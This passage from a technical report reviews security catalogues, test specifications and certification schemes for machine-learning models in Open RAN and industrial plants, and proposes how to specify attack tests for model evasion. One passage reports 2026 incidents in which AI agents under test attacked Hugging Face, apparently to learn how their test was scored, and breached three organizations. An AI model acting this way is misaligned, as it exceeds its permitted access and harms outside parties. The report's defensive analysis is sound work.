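The age of the sources explains part of the pattern. The Alliance and ETSI both relied partly on older threat lists, IEC 62443-3-3 is older still, and ETSI's copy of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's threat analysis was already out of date when ETSI published it. The Alliance does still add new threats. In February 2026 it added model dependency and watermark stripping (removing a hidden mark that identifies a model or its output) to its separate study on AI security. But agents and language models have changed faster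 than a committee can revise a specification, even a committee that publishes three times a year.

Other gaps come from a catalogue's sector scope. An Open RAN committee has good reason to leave out threats such as foam placed on vibration sensors, because covering every AI product would make its catalogue less useful to vendors of radio equipment. But a buyer may wrongly take the omission to mean that the threat is minor. The same problem can arise within one series, such as IEC 62443. Part 3-3 scores "absent" for purchased models, but part 4-1, on product development, has requirements for components from outside suppliers. Including part 4-1 would probably raise the score to "partly", so a plant owner should check which parts the contract names.

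Drift can be overlooked because security committees study deliberate harm, while safety committees study failures and accidents. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's definition of a threat includes "any circumstance or event" that could cause harm through an information system, but all 37 of its machine-learning entries concern attacks. If the water plant's security engineer leaves the alarm's accuracy to the safety engineer, and the safety engineer considers the alarm a computer matter, neither will test it after the bearings change.

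The last assumption is that the adversary is a person outside the system, or an insider with an account. In 2026, AI agents under test did harm that their operators had not asked for. OpenAI found in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to an independent investigation by METR (August 2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

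These cases are very weak evidence about the models in most pumps and radio controllers. A fault predictor outputs a number and can't look for another computer to attack. The agents in the tests were far more capable, had tools, and were working on hacking tasks, so the incidents also don't show how often a maintenance assistant would misbehave. The incidents do matter for a plant that gives a language model access to several systems. An access control list relies on programs with valid credentials doing what their owners intend. The plant should also restrict the network addresses an agent can reach, log its actions where it can't edit the log, and have a way to stop it without its cooperation.

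### False coverage

A cross-reference can also hide a gap by pairing a threat with a control that doesn't act on it. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's table of threats and security principles marks mutual authentication for all 37 machine-learning entries, so an analyst who counted marks could report 100 percent coverage from this principle alone. One of those entries is label manipulation (T-AIML-IM-3). Mutual authentication won't stop an employee whose job is to label data from entering false labels, because the employee's computer and the database will still authenticate each other.

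A less obvious case in the same document is T-AIML-IM-2, in which an attacker disturbs the inputs of a model already in use. The Alliance lists its vulnerabilities as weaknesses in data sources and in the training database. An engineer who acts on the second might restrict access to the database, record the threat as dealt with, and leave the live inputs as they were. Restricting access is sensible, but for this entry it would help only against a backdoor planted during training.

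Defenders of such tables can reply that nobody meant them as proof. The Alliance presents its analysis as an informative document that helps people define suitable controls, and calls the principles recommendations, not requirements. A broad mapping takes little work to make and helps an engineer remember to consider authentication before more exotic controls. Authentication helps against an attacker who breaks into the labelling tool from outside. A mapping narrow enough to exclude every doubtful case would also leave out some controls that work in particular networks.

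That is a fair defence of the table, but not of a percentage calculated from it. The O-RAN ALLIANCE has also kept revising the links. Version 8.0 of its threat analysis updated the vulnerabilities for the machine-learning entries, and it reported in July 2026 that version 9.0 refined the links between selected AI threats and assets. Annex D of its requirements catalogue separately maps threats to requirements. Version 14.0 added to that annex, and version 15.0 corrected it. A buyer should therefore use the newest annex instead of the old table of principles, and still check the links that matter most.

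To check a link between a control and a threat, an engineer can assume that the control works perfectly and ask what the attacker would have to do differently. With perfect authentication, an outsider who wants to change labels has to steal an account. A dishonest employee who already has access can act as before, so the link is false for that version of the threat. If a control forces only some attackers to change their plans, it covers only some routes, and the right answer is "partly".

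### Published gap analyses

In 2024, the O-RAN ALLIANCE began the largest published exercise for Open RAN, which assesses the specifications under the zero-trust assumption that an attacker may already be inside the network. It uses the maturity model of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which has five pillars (identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data), capabilities that cut across them, and four stages (traditional, initial, advanced and optimal). For each part of the network, the alliance's security group checks whether the specifications meet the "initial" stage and writes new requirements where they don't.

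In its review of 2025, the O-RAN ALLIANCE still listed five areas that needed more work, including backups, network segmentation and supply chain protection. In July 2026 it announced that its specifications had reached "initial", the second-lowest of four stages, as of the March release. This is progress on the controls that protect models as files and programs, but it is a self-assessment. The maturity model it uses also doesn't test whether a classifier withstands altered inputs, so an operator can't use the result as evidence about evasion.

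The Alliance's method uses labels that are worth copying. The July edition defines "Gap" and "No Gap" and replaces the label "Out of Scope for O-RAN" with "Not Applicable for O-RAN ALLIANCE Specifications". A gap can disappear because somebody writes a requirement or because somebody decides that the matter belongs elsewhere. For instance, the Alliance now says that its specifications don't cover contextual information beyond identity, which might be used in access decisions to detect that an rApp is requesting data at an unusual time. The operator then has to provide that information, so a good gap analysis should count the two kinds of closure separately.

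In *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G*, Liang and Zhang (2026) instead grade earlier surveys and reports on threats, privacy, security measures and standardization, with stated criteria for each. For threats, they ask whether an analysis has a clear structure and links its findings to particular components and interfaces. For standardization, they ask whether it examines the difference between what specifications require and what products do. They rate one report "strong" on threats, while noting that it has little empirical grounding, and "moderate" on privacy.

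Short written reasons make such grades more useful than bare percentages, because readers can see where they disagree. But Liang and Zhang grade how well a document discusses a subject. A survey could earn "strong" for describing evasion thoroughly even if it recommended a defence that doesn't work, so the grades can't replace checking individual clauses.

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, went furthest in quantifying gaps. They audited three governance documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the British data protection regulator's AI risk toolkit, and the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI. They identified 136 concerns and calculated four indices covering risk severity, ease of attack, the share of risks left open, and root causes. By their count, the NIST framework fails to address 69.23 percent of the risks they identified,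 and the British toolkit leaves 80 percent of the high-risk concerns unresolved.

The direction of these results is believable, since all three documents give general guidance on managing AI and were not meant to list technical controls. Reporting the results to two decimal places is harder to justify, because they depend on reviewers' judgements about what counts as a concern and what counts as addressed. The 69 percent figure also can't be compared with the 17 percent strict coverage of SP 800-53 in the table above, although both documents come from NIST. The first figure measures what a management framework leaves unaddressed, the second measures what a control catalogue covers, and the two use different lists of risks.

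## Testing whether a control is met

A catalogue may cover every threat that worries a buyer, but the delivered product may still meet none of its requirements. Buyers, certification bodies and regulators therefore ask suppliers for evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the control, because methods that work well for ordinary software reveal little about whether a model resists an attack.

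### Four kinds of evidence

In a document review, an assessor reads the supplier's designs and procedures. In a configuration check, the assessor inspects the product to see whether the control is active and how it is set. In a functional test, the tester gives the product inputs with known correct responses. In an attack test, the tester searches for a way to achieve a goal, such as overloading a radio cell.

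The table applies these to the signature on an xApp package and to the stadium xApp's resistance to false reports from phones.

| Evidence | Signature check | Resistance to evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | The design includes a signature check before installation | The supplier describes its adversarial training |
| Configuration check | The check is active and uses the vendor's real public key | The installed parameter file is the one from that training |
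| Functional test | The controller accepts a genuine package and refuses one with a changed byte | The model predicts the load correctly on ordinary match days |
| Attack test | The tester looks for a way around the check, such as an old package with a valid signature | The tester searches for false reports that overload a cell |

For the signature check, the first three kinds of evidence mostly establish whether the control is met. Altering any byte of a package changes its hash, so one altered package can represent all the others. The attack test is still useful for finding ways to bypass the check.

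A model's answer to one set of phone reports is weak evidence of how it will answer a slightly different set. A thousand correct predictions on ordinary match days show that the model is accurate, but the attacker will send reports that no ordinary match produces. The first three kinds of evidence show that the supplier took a precaution against evasion, but only an attack test shows whether the precaution helps, and only against the attacks the tester tried.

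### The Open RAN test specification

The O-RAN ALLIANCE keeps its security tests in a separate document from its threats and requirements. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (TS 104 105 V7.0.0, 2025) is a copy of the Alliance's version 07.00 from March 2024. Its three aims are to check that products implement the requirements, to imitate attacks and measure their effect on the service, and to find out whether the defences work. The last two aims would justify testing models by attacking them.

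Most test cases have the same form. The table summarises the test case for data that the near-real-time controller receives over the E2 link (clause 11.5.4.3).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | SEC-CTL-NEAR-RT-17: the controller verifies that values are valid and arrive no faster than a set rate, and logs a security event if either check fails |
| Threats | T-NEAR-RT-01, T-xApp-01 |
| Device under test | Near-real-time RIC |
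| Purpose | To validate the E2 traffic that the controller receives |
| Preconditions | The controller is running with its xApps, and somebody has defined the valid values and the maximum rate |
| Steps | The tester sends (1) valid data over one connection, (2) valid data over several connections, (3) invalid data, (4) data at exactly the maximum rate, and (5) a sudden burst above it |
| Expected result | The controller processes the data in steps 1, 2 and 4, discards the invalid data in step 3 and the excess in step 5, and logs both failures |
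| Evidence | Log files, traffic captures or reports |

This is a good functional test because it links a requirement to threats and a result, and because step 4 checks the exact limit, where programmers often make mistakes. But under the preconditions, whoever sets up the controller defines "valid". Suppose valid signal strengths run from −140 to −40 dBm (the usual unit for radio power). The controller passes if it discards a report of −500, even if it accepts a false report of −120 from a phone that actually receives −80.

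The chapter on xApps covers signatures and identity, and for signatures it refers to two general test cases, one for signing a package and one for verifying it. In the verification test (clause 9.5.2), the expected result is a successful verification, and a screenshot is enough evidence. The test doesn't include a bad signature, so a controller that accepted every package could pass. ETSI's copy has a test with an incorrect signature in the chapter on the cloud platform (18.4.2). A buyer who wants proof that forged xApps are rejected should ask for that result too.

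To check identity, the tester registers three xApp instances and confirms that each receives a unique identifier in the UUID version 4 format. A neighbouring test looks for the identifier in the xApp's certificate, but its example of a correct entry is a version 1 UUID, which would fail the first test. The mistake does little harm, although a laboratory that copied the example into its software would reject good products.

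### The empty chapter on machine learning

Chapter 10 of the test specification, "ML security validation for O-RAN system", names six uses of models, including traffic steering and beam management. Its only test clause, "ML Data Poisoning", contains the single word "Void".

Version 07.00 appeared while the Alliance was still adding machine-learning threats to its analysis, so the gap was understandable then. The Alliance's summaries of later editions mention no test for models. In March 2025, the O-RAN ALLIANCE listed many tests that it had revised during 2024, including those for xApps, but none for models. Its summary of version 13.00, from July 2026, focuses on certificates, malformed messages, logs, and encryption and access control for the radio units' links. The summaries may not mention every test, and one for models could have been added between versions 07.00 and 13.00. Before relying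 on the specification, a buyer should check chapter 10 of the edition named in the contract.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's priorities may explain the delay. In early 2025 it polled its member operators on what they needed for deployment and listed six security priorities from the results. These include newer encryption, certificate management and an assurance programme, but not machine learning. An operator that cannot yet manage certificates from several vendors has good reason to solve that problem first.

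Laboratories already have some of the equipment for an evasion test. The specification requires a phone or a phone emulator, and an emulator can simulate many phones at once, so a tester could program 40 emulated phones to report false values. The required fuzzing tool is less useful because it alters captured network messages to see whether the software mishandles them, while an evasion test needs well-formed measurements that cause the model to produce a wrong result.

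The specification also shows that the Alliance can set a numerical pass mark. In the test of authenticated time stamps, a component's clock should be accurate to within one second. A robustness test needs a numerical pass mark too, though choosing one for a model takes more work.

### The assurance programme with GSMA

Operators want an outside laboratory to run these tests once so that they don't each have to repeat them. The O-RAN ALLIANCE began defining a Security Assurance Program for this in September 2024 and planned to publish a first version in 2025. It is working with GSMA, whose Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) already covers conventional mobile equipment. Under NESAS, independent auditors review how a vendor develops and maintains its products, and a test laboratory checks each product against a security assurance specification.

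An assurance specification, or SCAS, selects the requirements that apply to one component and their test cases. Vendors fill in a conformance statement that lists what the product implements. The first SCAS, for the radio unit, appeared in July 2026 with a security certificate for that unit. The O-RAN ALLIANCE designed the specification for reuse in GSMA's NESAS scheme and in the version run by the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency.

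The second SCAS covers the O-DU, the computer that processes the radio unit's signals. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Inside O-RAN specification development* (2026), this SCAS had entered approval by August, with publication expected in October 2026. The Alliance also planned a SCAS for the management layer in 2026, but the August announcement doesn't mention it. The plan doesn't mention the near-real-time controller or xApps. A buyer of the stadium xApp therefore can't ask for an O-RAN security certificate at the end of 2026, unless the Alliance adds a SCAS for xApps outside its announced plan.

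Even a SCAS for xApps would have the same gaps as the test specification, because it uses existing test cases. If chapter 10 is still void, the laboratory has no test cases for poisoning or evasion, and the xApp could be certified on the basis of signatures, identifiers and encrypted connections alone.

Test centres follow the same pattern. CCI's *Security Testing*, the documentation of a research testbed in Virginia, describes security tests for the link between the radio unit and the O-DU. Testers check management logins, encryption and open ports, and try attacks such as guessing passwords, replaying messages and tampering with clock signals. These tests are worth running, but none would reveal a poisoned model.

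### Conformance with ETSI's baseline and IEC 62443

ETSI's AI baseline, EN 304 223, requires developers to test a model before release (provision 5.2.5-1) and operators to test the system before deployment (5.2.5-2). Neither provision specifies an attack, a method or a pass mark, so for now an assessor can do little more than check that a test took place and read the report.

The planned conformance document, TS 104 216, could change this. ETSI's earlier conformance document for consumer devices has the supplier describe how the product meets each provision. The assessor judges whether the described design is adequate, then tests whether the product matches the description. This method works for a password rule, but it could fail for the provision on withstanding adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2). An assessor could accept adversarial training as a suitable design and confirm that the supplier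 had used it, without anyone attacking the model. To avoid this, the drafters would need to require an attack test for that provision.

Certification under IEC 62443 is further developed. Under ISASecure, a certification programme for industrial automation, outside certification bodies assess components against part 4-2 of the series and the supplier's development process against part 4-1. Part 4-2 lists technical requirements similar to those for systems in part 3-3, so it does little about evasion. Part 4-1 is more promising because it requires suppliers to maintain a threat model for each product and test whether their measures work against the threats in it. The maker of the water plant's model would have to test its chosen measure against a foam-wrapped sensor only if its threat model listed that threat or the assessor objected to the omission.

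| Scheme | What it can certify | Who tests | How an evasion test could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-RAN assurance programme | The radio unit, since July 2026 | O-RAN test centres and other laboratories | Through a new test case and an assurance specification for xApps |
| ETSI's AI baseline | Nothing until the conformance document exists | The supplier and the operator, preferably with independent testers | Through the test method for provision 5.1.2-2 |
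| IEC 62443 | Components, systems and development processes | Outside certification bodies | Through the supplier's threat model under part 4-1 |

The water plant can get more from IEC 62443 than from the other two today if it asks to see the threat model as well as the certificate.

### Specifying a robustness test

Two laboratories will get comparable results from an attack test only if they imitate the same attacker. The earlier outcome requirement for the stadium said that the xApp should never push a cell above 90 percent of its capacity while 1 percent of the phones report false values. This could be the specification for testing it:

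| Item | Entry for the stadium xApp | What a supplier could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | One run with the parameter file, and one with only what a phone can observe | Test only the weaker attacker |
| Allowed change | Any valid reports from 40 of 4,000 phones | Use a single phone |
| Query budget | 43,200 attempts per situation | Stop after 100 |
| Time limit | 250 milliseconds for reports calculated live, and none for reports prepared beforehand | Rule out every attack that needs preparation |
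| Data set | 300 situations from several stadiums, unknown to the supplier | Train on the test data |
| Attack method | Two named methods, plus five days for the tester to devise others | Choose an old method that the defence already beats |
| Pass mark | No cell above 90 percent of capacity in any situation | Report a percentage and call it good |

The first entry is likely to cause the most argument. *2026.02 IORS* (Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, 2026) summarises a talk on validating AI in telecoms that distinguished black-box tests, which use a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box tests, which also examine its architecture and parameters. A supplier may object that a white-box test is unrealistic, and *Black Box Evasion Attacks on Data Driven Open RAN Apps* (Khoja, 2026) gives this objection some support. Khoja points out that a standard attack, the fast gradient sign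 method, needs access to the model's internals, which an Open RAN attacker usually lacks. Khoja adds that the method calculates a new change for every input, which is too slow for an xApp that decides within 10 milliseconds to one second.

These are good reasons to include a black-box run and a time limit, but weaker reasons to leave out the white-box run. A vendor may sell the same xApp to 20 operators, and a thief needs only one copy of its parameter file. The attacker can also do the slow calculation in advance by finding a single change that misleads the model on many inputs, then add that change to each report. The black-box run still belongs in the test because some defences, such as defensive distillation, hide the slope of the loss function without removing the weakness, so the supplier should pass both runs.

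The query budget is based on how the model is used. At four decisions a second, a three-hour match gives the attacker 43,200 chances to send an input and observe the result. This budget is generous because an attacker's phone can observe little more than which cell serves it. A tester could justify a smaller budget by measuring how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and should include that measurement in the report.

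Khoja also points out that an rApp manages many cells, so an attacker has to steer the whole system towards a particular effect rather than just change an output. The test should therefore measure what happens to the network, and the pass mark should be based on that. An attack could change a model's answer in half of the situations without overloading any cell, or change it only once and leave 3,000 people without service.

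### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a laboratory draws 300 situations at random, runs the model on each, and finds no failures. Let p be the probability that the model fails on a situation drawn in this way. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

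(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 300, p is 0.99 percent. If the true failure rate were higher, the laboratory would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent |
| 300 | 1.0 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.10 percent |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent |

One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 percent. A laboratory that wants to allow one failure and still claim a bound of 1 percent needs 473 trials.

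At an error rate of 1 percent, an xApp that makes 345,600 decisions a day could make 3,456 wrong ones. The laboratory would need about a million trials without a failure to lower that bound to one wrong decision a day.

Independent test situations are hard to collect. At one reading every 250 milliseconds, 300 consecutive readings cover 75 seconds of one match, and a model that handles the first reading well will probably handle the rest. Taking one situation from each match solves this, but a stadium with a match every two weeks would need more than 11 years to supply 300, so the specification above uses several stadiums. A simulator can produce more situations, but the bound then applies to simulated matches, which may differ from real ones.

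The larger problem is that the bound on p holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. An attacker can choose inputs differently and needs only one that fails, however small p is. Suppose the model fails on one in every 100,000 possible sets of reports. The laboratory has a 0.3 percent chance of finding a failure in 300 random trials, so it will almost certainly report none. An attacker who guessed at random four times a second would find one after about seven hours on average. An attacker who used the network's reactions to guide the search would probably need much less time, and could then send the same reports at every match.

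The statistics are still useful if the laboratory counts a full attack as one trial. It can draw a situation at random, make all 43,200 attempts on it, and record a failure if any attempt succeeds. If 300 such trials produce no failures, the attack succeeds in less than about 1 percent of situations like those tested. This result is much stronger, but it applies only to that attack. A better method could succeed more often, and a real attacker can wait for the match at which the network is closest to its limit.

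Sampling gives a bound that holds against every attacker when the defender makes the random draw, as in randomized smoothing. But that bound doesn't cover changes as large as those from 40 phones that can report anything.

### Retraining and the life of a certificate

A test result applies to the version the laboratory tested. The report template in the Open RAN specification has fields for each device's serial number, software version and hardware version, but none for the model. If the operator retrains the stadium xApp without changing the program code, the software version may stay the same while every parameter changes, and a reader of the report could not tell that the result is out of date. The template has a free field for parameters and settings, where a careful laboratory would enter the parameter file's hash.

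Not every change affects every result:

| Change | Results that still apply | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the same parameter file to a new server | Evasion, membership inference | Access control, timing |
| Changing an alarm threshold or decision limit | Signatures, access control | Evasion |
| Compressing the parameters so that the model runs faster | Signatures, access control | Accuracy, evasion, membership inference |
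| Retraining on new data from the same sources | Signatures, access control | Accuracy, evasion, poisoning, membership inference |
| Adding a data source or a new kind of input | Few | Nearly all, after a new threat analysis |
| Replacing the pre-trained model underneath | Few | Nearly all, as for a new product |

The catalogues give little guidance on retesting a model after it changes. ETSI's baseline recommends but doesn't require that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again (5.4.1-2), and it doesn't define "major". The O-RAN ALLIANCE lists "model agility via retraining" among its measures, which encourages operators to change their models often. If the stadium operator retrains after every match and a laboratory needs three weeks for an evaluation, each result will apply to a model that the operator has already replaced.

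The EU and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) take a better approach, which lets makers plan for changes in advance. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The FDA lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will be tested. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

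An assurance scheme for industry could do the same. The laboratory would examine the retraining procedure once, along with the permitted data sources and the automatic tests that every new model must pass before installation. The certificate would remain valid as long as the operator stayed within those limits. NESAS and IEC 62443-4-1 already assess development processes, so auditors would find this familiar. The automatic tests would still miss most backdoors. Restricting who can supply training data and running a full laboratory test once or twice a year would reduce that risk but not remove it.

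### Signs of a paper exercise

A buyer can often recognise a weak test without repeating it. Any of these should prompt questions:

- The tester used a fixed list of attacks, all older than the defence.
- The report gives a success rate but no pass mark, or the supplier chose the pass mark after seeing the results.
- All the evidence comes from the vendor, and nobody outside the company has had access to the model.
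- The report doesn't identify the parameter file.
- Every test case has valid input and expects success.
- The attack also fails against an undefended version of the model, which usually means that the tester ran it badly.
- A claim about robustness rests on randomly drawn inputs.

Only the first of these is partly due to timing. The O-RAN ALLIANCE produces three batches of specifications a year, and each goes through two rounds of approval, a 60-day review of patent and other rights, and a final vote by the board. An attack published in August 2026 came too late for the July batch, so a test for it could not appear before the November batch, which will probably come out in early 2027. A specification can avoid some of this delay if it requires testers to use current methods and doesn't list specific ones.

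### What assessors reply

Assessors have practical reasons for preferring fixed tests. A certificate is useful because a product that passes in one laboratory would also pass in another. ETSI's copy of the test specification calls for consistent set-ups so that results are fair and comparable. If the tester has five days to invent attacks, the result depends on the tester's skill, and a supplier tested by a specialist could fail while a competitor tested by a beginner passes. Specialists are also scarce and expensive, and small suppliers would find the cost hardest to bear.

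The objection about repeatability is the stronger of the two, though other security schemes have partly addressed it. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products, evaluators rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. Evaluators may still find different attacks, but they share a scale for deciding whether a successful attack should count against the product.

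Much of the attack test also takes less effort than the objection suggests. The stadium specification's 300 situations, with 43,200 attempts each, require about 13 million runs of the model. If a simulator needs 10 milliseconds per run, testing one named attack takes 36 hours on one computer, or less than four hours on ten. Once somebody has written the software, the operator can rerun it after every retraining.

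The tester's five days remain expensive and hard to repeat. A scheme could base the pass or fail decision on the fixed list of named attacks, which any laboratory can run with the same settings, and have the tester spend the five days looking for others. If the tester finds one that works, the supplier would have to fix the weakness or disclose it to the operator, and the scheme could add the attack to the list in its next edition. Suppliers would know in advance which attacks their products must withstand, though a product certified just before the new edition could remain vulnerable until its next test.
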